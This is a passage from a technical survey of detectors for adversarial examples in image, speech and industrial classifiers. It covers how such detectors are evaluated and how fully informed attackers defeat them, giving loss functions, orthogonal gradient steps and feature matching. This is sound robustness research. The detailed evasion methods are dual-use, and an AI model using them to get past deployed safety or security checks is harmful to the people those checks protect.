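| SRNet, Bonnet and colleagues | ImageNet | PGD | 88% | 93% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Two Hawkeye detectors, Koo and colleagues | ImageNet | FGSM, ε = 2/255 | over 85% | about 53%* | 8.8% | about 40% |
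| Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Average of eleven | – | 84.5% | 4.9% | at most 15.5%* |

The SRNet result is the best evidence that a detector can stop most attacks of this kind, because SRNet was tested on large photographs and on an attack it had not been trained on. However, rounding the pixel values more carefully defeated SRNet.

Bechtle and colleagues' result is about as large but is weaker evidence about images. Their attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated particle collisions so that a small fully connected network confuses, for example, Higgs boson events with background. Physicists validate a simulation by checking the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features, so the attack keeps both almost unchanged across the whole dataset. It doesn't limit how much any single event changes, which may make altered events easier to detect. Bechtle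 and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on the same attack.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gives a detector with a proof, using networks in which the gap between any two logits can change by at most L for each unit of L2 distance between inputs. An attack that makes the network label a cat as "dog" starts from an image where the "dog" logit is no higher than the "cat" logit. After a change of size ε or less, the "dog" logit can be higher by at most L · ε. A detector that rejects every image whose top logit leads the next by L · ε or less will therefore reject every successful attack of size ε or less, whatever the attacker knows.

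With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector rejects every image with a lead of 0.5 or less, including clean ones. A larger budget therefore raises the false-positive rate. The proof also works only if L is known and fairly small, which isn't the case for ordinary CNNs. For a second detector in the same paper, the proof covers 64% to 80% of successful attacks within the budget, though in tests the detector rejected almost all of them.

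### Sixteen out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs unlike a classifier's training data, such as a photograph of a texture given to a classifier of animals. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 OOD detectors that can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. They attacked only the classifier, using PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD. Masked PGD changes one small region of the image with no limit on ε, so the change is visible.

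All 16 detectors performed poorly overall. The table gives the AUCs of four of them for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. Each attack fooled this classifier on at least 93% of images.

| Detector | PGD | Masked PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
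| Highest softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Twelve of the 16 OOD detectors had an AUC below 0.06 against PGD, so they almost always scored an attacked image as more normal than a clean one. Many OOD detectors treat low confidence as a warning sign, and PGD makes the classifier very confident of the wrong class. Reversing the score would catch these images, but it would make the detector worse than chance against DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

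The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features f(x) are from the average μ for a class, relative to their normal spread Σ:

M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

If two uncorrelated features normally vary by 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the score, while the same shift in the second adds 25. The score therefore rises sharply when features move in directions where clean images hardly vary, which is where Li and Li had found traces of adversarial examples. But Mahalanobis distance detected DeepFool no better than chance, perhaps because DeepFool's much smaller changes move the features less.

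An attacker who knows nothing about the detector may still happen to choose the attack that works best against it. Of the 16 detectors, relative Mahalanobis distance had the best worst-case result on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-positive rate, the joint success rate was 49% for PGD and 43% for DeepFool. The worst case was masked PGD, at about 52%, assuming that the detector accepts successful and failed attacks equally often.

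### Detectors for industrial systems

Factories and power networks use intrusion detection systems to spot hostile activity. An evasion attack makes such activity look normal. To detect these attacks, Babadi, Karimipour and Islam (2023) combined four kinds of model in *An Ensemble Learning to Detect Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*: decision trees, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), AdaBoost (a series of simple models, each trained with more weight on the examples earlier ones got wrong) and a CNN. They trained the ensemble on clean and adversarial data.

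*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ensemble reached 98% to 99% detection accuracy. The attacks were decision-based, meaning the attacker sees only the system's final answers and tries many inputs to find a change that works. Meskini and colleagues object that the test covered only two types of attack and no attacks transferred from a substitute model.

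As with Metzen and colleagues' detector, the ensemble's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many attacks it misses. At 98% accuracy, it could miss up to 4% of attacks if they make up half of the test inputs, and up to 20% if they make up a tenth. The accuracy also doesn't measure how often the attacks would have succeeded without the ensemble.

Meskini and colleagues ran their own tests on two small datasets, electric vehicle charging sessions and sensor readings from a simulated clean room. The attacker trained a substitute network, used it to alter the data, and passed the altered data to six anomaly detection systems. One of these, built with the decision-tree method CatBoost, missed 8% of anomalous charging sessions without an attack. Under PGD, it missed 16% at ε = 0.11 and 32% at ε = 0.31.

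To catch the altered data, Meskini and colleagues trained a separate CatBoost model on PGD and a related attack. Its F1 score against PGD was 0.94 on the charging data and 0.99 on the sensor data. F1 combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of rejected inputs that really are attacks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 0.94 means a detection rate of at least 0.94 / (2 − 0.94), or about 89%, because precision can't exceed 1. The detector did equally well on two attacks missing from its training data, but these were closely related to PGD and made on the same substitute network.

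Feature squeezing, adapted to tables of numbers, did much worse. Its best F1 was 0.52 on the charging data and 0.79 on the sensor data, and most scores were far lower. This may be partly because Meskini and colleagues used one threshold for every model and dataset, while Xu and colleagues set a separate one for each dataset.

### What inflates the figures

The joint success rate depends on the choice of attack, which affects both how often the classifier is fooled and how often the detector misses the tampering. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled Lorenz and colleagues' classifier on 59% of images, compared with 99.9% for PGD, and they advise against relying on FGSM. But an attack that fools the classifier less often isn't always easier to detect. A²D, which attacks each input again to see how easily its label changes, caught 99.7% of images from the basic iterative method but only 81% of those from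 FGSM. A test therefore needs several strong attacks, and the worst result matters more than the average.

Testing a detector on the attack it was trained on raises the detection rate further, as Metzen and colleagues' cross-tests showed. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) handles this well by reporting two sets of results. In one, a separate detector is trained on each attack. In the other, a detector trained only on PGD is tested on four other attacks and still performs strongly. Some of these attacks are similar to PGD, although the C&W attack is a harder test. One of the similar attacks is iterative FGSM with momentum, and another, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, two of which are PGD variants.

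The same kind of detector can also score very differently in different papers. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector was 91.3% accurate against PGD, compared with 97.8% for the paper's new detector and 74.4% for feature squeezing. If half of the test images were attacked, the Mahalanobis detector must have caught at least 82.6% of them, yet Lorenz and colleagues' version caught 52% on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the original Mahalanobis detector can use examples of the attack to decide how much weight to give each layer.

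Almost any detector can achieve a high detection rate if it rejects enough clean images. A²D detects 94% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but it also rejects 13.4% of clean images. Such errors are especially harmful in the system that *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* proposes, which attacks each rejected image again to push it back into its original class. If the rejected image was clean, this attack turns it into an adversarial example.

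At the other extreme, *VoteAlign* tests detectors on 100,000 clean images at false-positive rates below 0.1%. In that test, feature squeezing caught 38% of successful PGD attacks, while the detectors GeoLID and Defend-CLIP caught 28% and 0.6%. The stricter threshold may not explain the whole difference between feature squeezing's 38% and the 86% that Xu and colleagues reported on ImageNet, because *VoteAlign* used transformer classifiers.

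A defender also has to choose the threshold before the attacks arrive. Yun and colleagues use a simple rule. To allow a false-positive rate of α, they sort the scores of n clean images and set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and α = 1%, k is 990. A new clean image is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps around the sorted scores, and 10 of those gaps lie above the threshold, so its chance of rejection is 1%.

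A detection threshold works only if new clean images resemble the ones used to set it. In *VoteAlign*, GeoLID with a threshold set on other data caught 84% of attacks on satellite photographs but rejected 57% of the clean ones. With a threshold set on satellite photographs, it rejected only 0.2% of clean images but caught only 29% of attacks. Feature squeezing was much steadier. It caught 39% of attacks with the first threshold and 35% with the second, and rejected 0.45% and 0.15% of clean images.

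Detection is also easier on simple datasets. A²D caught 99.9% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, with nearly the same false-positive rate. Some results are uncertain because the test sets were small. Xu and colleagues used 100 images for each attack, so a measured detection rate of 85% could easily be 7 percentage points too high or too low.

Some figures depend on information that a deployed detector doesn't have. Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered copies and checked whether the difference between the two grew unusually sharply from one layer of the network to the next. It did for 88% of attacked copies and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. Measuring this growth requires the clean original, so these percentages are not the detection and false-positive rates of a deployed detector. Their actual detector works from a single image. It estimates the features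 of earlier layers from the last one and checks for large errors concentrated in a few layers. It also checks whether slight changes to the image alter the output more than the inner features would suggest.

Finally, a paper may credit the detector with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. FGSM fooled the classifier on 59% of CIFAR-10 images, and the best of the 16 OOD detectors against it accepted 55% of attacked images. If the detector is equally likely to accept failed and successful attacks, about 32.5% of attacks both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. The detector therefore cut successful attacks from 59% to about 32.5%, a reduction of 45%. Reporting that the system stopped 67.5% of attacks would overstate the detector's effect, because 41% of the images never fooled the classifier. *VoteAlign* avoids this problem by computing detection rates over its 3,066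 successful attacks only.

### Checking the attack with a planted example

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test to tell these apart. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

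1. Draw random altered copies of the image. Some lie well within the perturbation budget, and one or more lie exactly at its limit.
2. Run all of them through the classifier's existing layers, except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. It must separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class classifier.

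The copies at the limit are now adversarial examples within the budget, so a competent attack should find one of them or a similar example. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They also try random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy to be informative. The test gets easier with more planted examples and harder with more inner copies.

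The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. The attack used to evaluate one defence scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example for 96% of images, because a programming error let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. Fixing the error and running the attack for more steps reduced that defence's accuracy on attacked images from 60% to 1% or less.

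When a defence includes a detector, a sound attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must also pass the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues redraw the copies at the limit until the detector accepts them. But the detector may accept nearly everything in this artificial task, and an attack that ignores it could then succeed by luck. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an image that the detector would normally reject.

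Three of the 13 defences used detectors, each set to a 5% false-positive rate, and the original evaluations of all three failed the test. One evaluation used an attack that did not account for the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also imitates the inner features of an unaltered image. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy on attacked images from a reported 99% to below 12%.

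An attack can pass the test and still give misleading results, as happened in two flawed evaluations. In one, this happened because random changes already succeeded on more than 75% of images. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label. As a result, it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistake on images the classifier already got wrong.

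## How does an attacker who knows about the detector get past it?

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The attacker usually expresses both conditions as a loss and minimises it by gradient descent. The hard part is writing a loss for which this works, and several detectors looked robust only because their designers had tested them with a poorly chosen loss.

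### Ten early detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested all ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They used the L2 version of the C&W attack and always aimed for a chosen wrong class. Against an undefended classifier, the attack changed MNIST images by an average L2 distance of 2.05. The table gives the results for attackers who ignore the detector and for those who know everything about it.

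| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier (Grosse and colleagues) | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | 100% success, L2 change of 2.26 |
| Second network on pixels (Gong and colleagues) | Detects 98% on MNIST | 100% success, L2 change of 2.31 |
| Branch off the inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Complete success, L2 change of 0.227 instead of 0.169 |
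| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attack changes only the main components |
| Classifier that sees only the main PCA components | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary CNN |
| PCA of the inner layers (Li and Li) | First stage detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Not tested |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Finds no difference | Not tested |
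| Density of final-layer features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, L2 change of 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | Detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, L2 change of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| 3×3 blur before classification (Li and Li) | Undoes 80% of attacks | Succeeds with no extra change |

Some detectors failed even against attackers who had not adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images made with FGSM and JSMA, but only 81% of those made with C&W, and it wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train, so Metzen and colleagues might have trained a better one. But the 99% detection rate suggests that the copy worked as intended and that most of the drop came from C&W being a stronger attack.

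The density detector measures how close an image's final-layer features are to those of training images in the predicted class. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original, so no threshold could have made the detector work.

Carlini and Wagner's results for Li and Li's full chain of SVMs may not apply to the design Li and Li proposed. Carlini and Wagner report that the chain wrongly rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. But they describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage does, whereas Li and Li's rejects one only if every stage does. Under the any-stage rule, five independent stages with 37% false positives each would reject 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%, of clean images. Still, a first stage that detects 62% of attacks with 37% false positives is poor under either rule.

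### Treating "detected" as one more class

A fully informed attacker can attack Grosse and colleagues' detector directly, because its extra class is already part of the classifier. When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to join the two. Carlini and Wagner did this with a function G that has one output for each of the N ordinary classes and one more for "detected":

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ  for i ≤ N

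G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F gives the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 8, for "dog", and the detector's logit is 0.5. The extra output is 1.5 × 8 = 12, so G outputs "detected". If the attacker lowers the detector's logit to −0.5, the extra output falls to 4 and G outputs "dog". This works as long as the classifier's largest logit is positive. Any image that G assigns to the target class therefore fools both networks, and the attacker can run the ordinary C&W attack on G as if it were a single classifier.

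Using the detector's probability instead of its logit would spoil the attack, because the probability's slope shrinks sharply as the logit moves away from 0. At a logit of 0, the probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. At a logit of 10, the probability is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005, more than 5,000 times smaller. As with the classifier's own probabilities, no single value of the C&W attack's constant c suits gradients that vary this much. G avoids this problem because it is mostly linear and stays on the scale of the logits.

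The attack on G succeeded on every image against Gong and colleagues' detector, but it needed 13% more distortion than an attack on the classifier alone. The direct attack on Grosse and colleagues' classifier also always succeeded, with 10% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, both attacks needed less than 5% more distortion.

Metzen and colleagues' detector raised the average L2 change an attacker needed by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. This adds little protection, because even the larger change is invisible. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it alters each by about one brightness level out of 255.

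The blur was even easier to overcome. Averaging each 3×3 block of pixels is a convolution, so the attacker can treat it as an extra first layer and optimise through it.

### The detector that survived the first attempt

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, usually only during training. Feinman and colleagues' detector leaves it on, runs the classifier many times on the same image and measures how much the probabilities vary:

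U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

Here Fᵣ(x) is the vector of probabilities from run r, and L is the number of runs, which Carlini and Wagner set to 30. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If 15 runs give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other 15 give "dog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so U is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST with under 1% false positives.

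Carlini and Wagner first built a version of G that used U in place of the detector's logit, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. On that result alone, dropout would have seemed a partly successful defence against a fully informed attacker.

The attack had failed because U uses probabilities, so its gradient had the scaling problem that G was meant to avoid. They therefore gave up on a single combined function. Instead, they drew K fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and averaged the ordinary C&W loss over them:

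ℓ′(x′) = (1/K) Σⱼ ℓ_Zⱼ(x′)

If every version assigns an image to the target class, new random versions probably will too, which makes U small. This loss has no term for the detector, yet the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Dropout forced the attacker to change the images more. The L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was almost noticeable, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for later work.

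### Attacking without the detector's parameters

Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who knows about Grosse and colleagues' detector but not the parameters. They split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and attacked one network with images made on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 change of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, it succeeded equally often with an average change of 5.1. Not knowing the parameters therefore forces the attacker to change the images much more, but the detector increases the change by only 4%.

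For Metzen and colleagues' detector, the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the detector's parameters. Images that just crossed the boundary transferred 84% of the time. Pushing them further past it raised this to 98%, with 28% more distortion. (Carlini and Wagner give these two figures for MNIST, although they describe the detector as one designed for CIFAR-10.)

The attack on the dropout detector transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. It already had to work on random versions of the network, so a network with different weights was only slightly harder to fool. An attacker with just 5% of the training data could build a separate density estimate and use it to get past the density detector, with no more distortion than an attacker who knew everything.

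Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore did little to protect these designs. In each case, though, the attacker knew the type of detector and had data much like the defender's.

### How a weighted sum of two losses goes wrong

Many later evaluations combined the two aims more simply, by adding the losses:

total loss = L_classifier + λ · L_detector

The attacker can use gradient descent to minimize the sum of two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one, weighted by λ, for evading the detector. This often fails because gradient descent can lower the sum by further reducing the loss for a goal the image already meets, while the other goal remains unmet (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*).

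Suppose the attacker minimises the classifier loss plus λ times the detector loss, and each loss is below 0 when that part of the system is fooled. Image A has a classifier loss of 2 and a detector loss of −5, so it gets past the detector but the classifier still labels it correctly. Image B has a loss of −1 on both, so it fools both. With λ = 1, A's total is −3 and B's is −2, so the optimiser chooses A. With λ = 0.5, the totals are −0.5 and −1.5, so it chooses B.

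Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attacker uses part of a limited budget on more evasion than necessary. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and a value that works at the start of the search may fail near the end.

TriScore is an out-of-distribution detector that combines three signals from a trained classifier: whether its logits look unusual, how close the image is to a class boundary, and whether flipping or cropping the image changes the probabilities. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, first tested it against ten attacks that were not designed to evade it. Its average AUC on four ImageNet classifiers was between 0.62 and 0.72, which is weak but better than any of the 15 other detectors they tried.

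They then gave the attacker full knowledge of TriScore and ran 40 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They scaled the gradients of the two aims to the same length before combining them, so that only λ determined the balance between them. The table gives the joint success rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The last column is calculated from the number of test images that each classifier got right before the attack. ResNet-50 and RegNet are CNNs, and the other two are transformers.

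| Classifier | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Classifier's errors without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19% |

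On Swin-T, TriScore appears to stop most attacks when the attacker ignores it, but almost none when the attacker chooses a good weight. On ResNet-50, it does poorly even when the attacker ignores it.

At λ = 4, the joint success rates are almost the same as the classifiers' ordinary error rates. The attack probably caused very few new errors, because it was optimized almost entirely to evade TriScore. Someone who tested only this weight on ResNet-50 could have reported that TriScore limits a fully informed attacker to a 24% success rate.

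Comparing an adaptive attack with one that ignores the detector can reveal this mistake. A fully informed attacker can always run the second attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse must be badly built, as happened here on three of the four classifiers. But a weak attack can still pass this check. On Swin-T, the attack with λ = 4 does slightly better than the one that ignores TriScore, but far worse than the best attack. Adaptive tests with a single fixed weight, such as the one in *GraphRectify*, therefore give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

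Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that TriScore isn't robust to this attacker. The images made to fool TriScore also got past five simpler detectors, which the attack had not targeted, at least 99% of the time.

### Orthogonal gradients

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the weight by working on one condition at a time. At each step of their *selective* attack, the attacker changes the image to fool the classifier if it doesn't yet give the target class, and to fool the detector otherwise.

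The two gradients can still conflict. If they point in nearly opposite directions, each step against the detector undoes the last step against the classifier. The *orthogonal* attack therefore removes the conflicting part of each step. With a as the direction that helps most against the classifier and b as the direction that helps most against the detector, a step against the classifier becomes

a − ( a·b / ‖b‖² ) · b

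Suppose a = (3, 4) and b = (−1, 0). A full step along a would move the image by 3 in the direction that makes it look more suspicious to the detector. Since a·b = −3, the formula gives (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). To a first approximation, this step leaves the detector's score unchanged and keeps 16/25, or 64%, of the progress against the classifier. Steps against the detector work the same way, with a and b exchanged.

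Bryniarski and colleagues used the two attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- **Honeypot** plants hidden patterns in the classifier during training. Gradient attacks tend to find these patterns, and the detector looks for the neuron activity that they cause.
- **Dense Layer Analysis** trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers.
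- The **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector** compares the classifier with a second one that receives a transformed version of the image.
- **SPAM** is the smaller of the two steganalysis feature sets that Liu and colleagues used.

They tested SPAM on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. Each attack targeted a random wrong class and counted as successful only if the classifier gave that class and the detector accepted the image. The table gives the result of the more successful of the two attacks in each case, except for SPAM, on which they ran only the orthogonal attack to save time.

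| Detector | Success in the designers' own tests | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 5% false positives | ε = 0.031, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

With the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of about 0.031 (8/255) and a 5% false-positive rate, the classifiers' accuracy and the detection rate were both 0%. Except for SPAM, the detectors stopped few attacks even when set to reject half of all clean images. The Honeypot detector had an AUC of 0.994 against FGSM, but a better attack evades it easily.

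The selective attack sometimes works better than the orthogonal attack. Against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the orthogonal attack. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying either one blindly to new defences.

The SPAM result has limitations. SPAM counts how often particular pixel differences occur, and counts have no useful gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues replaced them with a smooth approximation. They also used a small neural network in place of Liu and colleagues' conventional classifier, and they didn't attack the larger SRM feature set, which had detected more. The result still undermines the argument that an attacker can't follow gradients through a detector of this kind, because the attacker only needs a smooth function that behaves similarly.

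### Making the image look clean from the inside

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had been tested this way, but the researchers found a stronger attack on every one. Five of the 13 detect and reject suspicious inputs.

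One of these, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to the image and checks how much the gap between the top logit and each of the others shrinks. Suppose the noise reduces the gap from 5 to 4.5 for a typical clean image. A C&W image just past the boundary might go from 0.1 to −3, and a very confident PGD image from 20 to 8. Both gaps fall by much more than 0.5, so the detector catches both attacks.

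The attacker therefore needs an image that is neither too close to the boundary nor too far from it. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image x_t from another class and minimised

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

where z gives the logits. An image that matches the logits of a clean dog should look like a clean dog to anything that depends on those logits. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images with one type of noise and 10% with ten types, compared with the 71% that its designers had claimed. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%.

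An attacker can also match a clean image's features in a network's inner layers. Another defence combines three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detection step. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores mattered much. Attacking that score alone brought accuracy below 5%, and the detection step caught only 10% to 20% of the images, even though the attack didn't try to evade it. When they then matched the inner features of a clean image from another class, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

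A detector that measures distances between features might seem harder to evade, because adversarial images often have unusual features. But the features come from a network that the attacker can also optimise against. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features are from normal, on an unusual kind of attack. An adversarial example in this study is an image with a large, clearly visible change that the classifier still labels correctly, even though people can no longer recognise it:

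D(x, x′) > ε  and  f(x′) = y

Here D is the L2 distance, y is the correct label, and ε is the minimum change instead of the maximum. At a 5% false-positive rate, two detectors based on the classifier's confidence and logits caught none of these images, while the Mahalanobis detector caught all of them. An adaptive attacker then evaded the Mahalanobis detector and still succeeded against the classifier just as often. These results are weaker evidence about evasion attacks, because keeping the correct label is easier than forcing a wrong one, but they suggest that an attacker can make an image's features look normal even when the image itself looks nothing like the training data.

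Hu and colleagues designed a detector that applies two tests to each image. It rejects the image if random noise changes the prediction much, which should catch adversarial images near the classifier's decision boundary. It also rejects the image if an attack takes too many steps to change its label, which should catch adversarial images far from the boundary, where the classifier is overconfident.

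The designers tested the detector with a loss made of four terms, which is even harder to balance than two. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial image x′ with PGD and looked along the straight line between it and the original:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

If x_α fails the noise test, it is too close to the boundary, so the attacker moves it further in. If it fails the step test, the attacker moves it back towards the boundary. A binary search usually finds a point that passes both tests, and if it doesn't, the attacker starts again with a new x′. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either.

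One detector for speech recognition compares the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its opening part, because tampering often makes the two differ. The designers' own attack on it sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was flawed, since an attacker who can add unlimited noise should eventually succeed. They optimised the recording so that the whole was transcribed as a chosen phrase, and openings of several lengths as the matching parts of that phrase. This attack succeeded every time, and the typical change to the sound wave rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

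The remaining detector resisted much better. It consists of one network per class, each trained on attacks against itself. The designers' attack had raised the scores of all the networks for wrong classes, although only the network for the predicted class decides whether the system accepts the image. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, so no steps were wasted on the others. At a 5% false-positive rate, accuracy on attacked images fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the system and from 55% to 37% in the other. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

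## Does training the detector on adaptive attacks help?

Adversarial training strengthens a classifier by training it on attacks against itself, and a defender can treat a detector the same way. Metzen and colleagues tried this on their own detector, the small CNN that branches off the classifier's inner layers. They first built a *dynamic* adversary, which knows both networks and changes the image in steps:

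xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls(xₙ, y)) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det(xₙ, 1)) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, J_det is the detector's loss for the label 1 ("adversarial"), and Clip keeps the image within the perturbation budget. The attacker wants to raise both losses. The attack uses only the classifier's loss when σ = 0 and only the detector's when σ = 1.

The rule uses only the signs of the gradients, so a pixel value moves by the full step α when the two signs agree. When they disagree, it moves by (1 − 2σ) · α in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Metzen and colleagues used α = 0.25 brightness levels out of 255, so with σ = 0.3 the two moves are 0.25 and 0.1. They found that the attack needed steps this small to work.

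The test on CIFAR-10 used ε = 1 on the same scale and counted only images that fooled the classifier, since an attacker can always evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged. With σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the attack brought a detector trained on fixed attacks close to chance and reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%.

To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues generated the attacks during training instead of beforehand. The adversary altered each image in a batch with a probability of 0.5, using the detector's current weights and a random σ. Training was stable in practice, although the attacker and detector could have kept adapting to each other without settling. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

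That is a clear improvement, but 70% is not high. If half of the test images were attacked, it could mean the detector caught 45% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images. The attack budget was also only an eighth of the 8/255 that later tests on CIFAR-10 use. Metzen and colleagues suggest that training may have left fewer images that fool both networks, or may have made such images harder for gradient descent to find. In the second case, a better attack would still succeed. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on this design doesn't settle the matter, because they describe training their copy of the detector only on fixed attacks.

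*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports a similar recovery. The attacker used a weighted sum of the two losses, and 20 steps against the detector cut its detection rate to 50.67%. After five rounds of training on new attacks, the rate was 95.74%. But 20 steps is a short attack, and attacks that use a weighted sum of losses often fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

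### A hardened detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained one detector per class. These are the detectors that proved the most resistant of the five that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. The detector hₖ for class k minimises

E[ max L(hₖ(x + δ), 0) : x not in class k ] + E[ L(hₖ(x), 1) : x in class k ]

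where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to accept clean dogs and to reject cats and trucks that an attacker has altered to get past it. When the classifier's answer is "dog", the system consults only the "dog" detector. The training is asymmetrical because the attacker alters only images from other classes.

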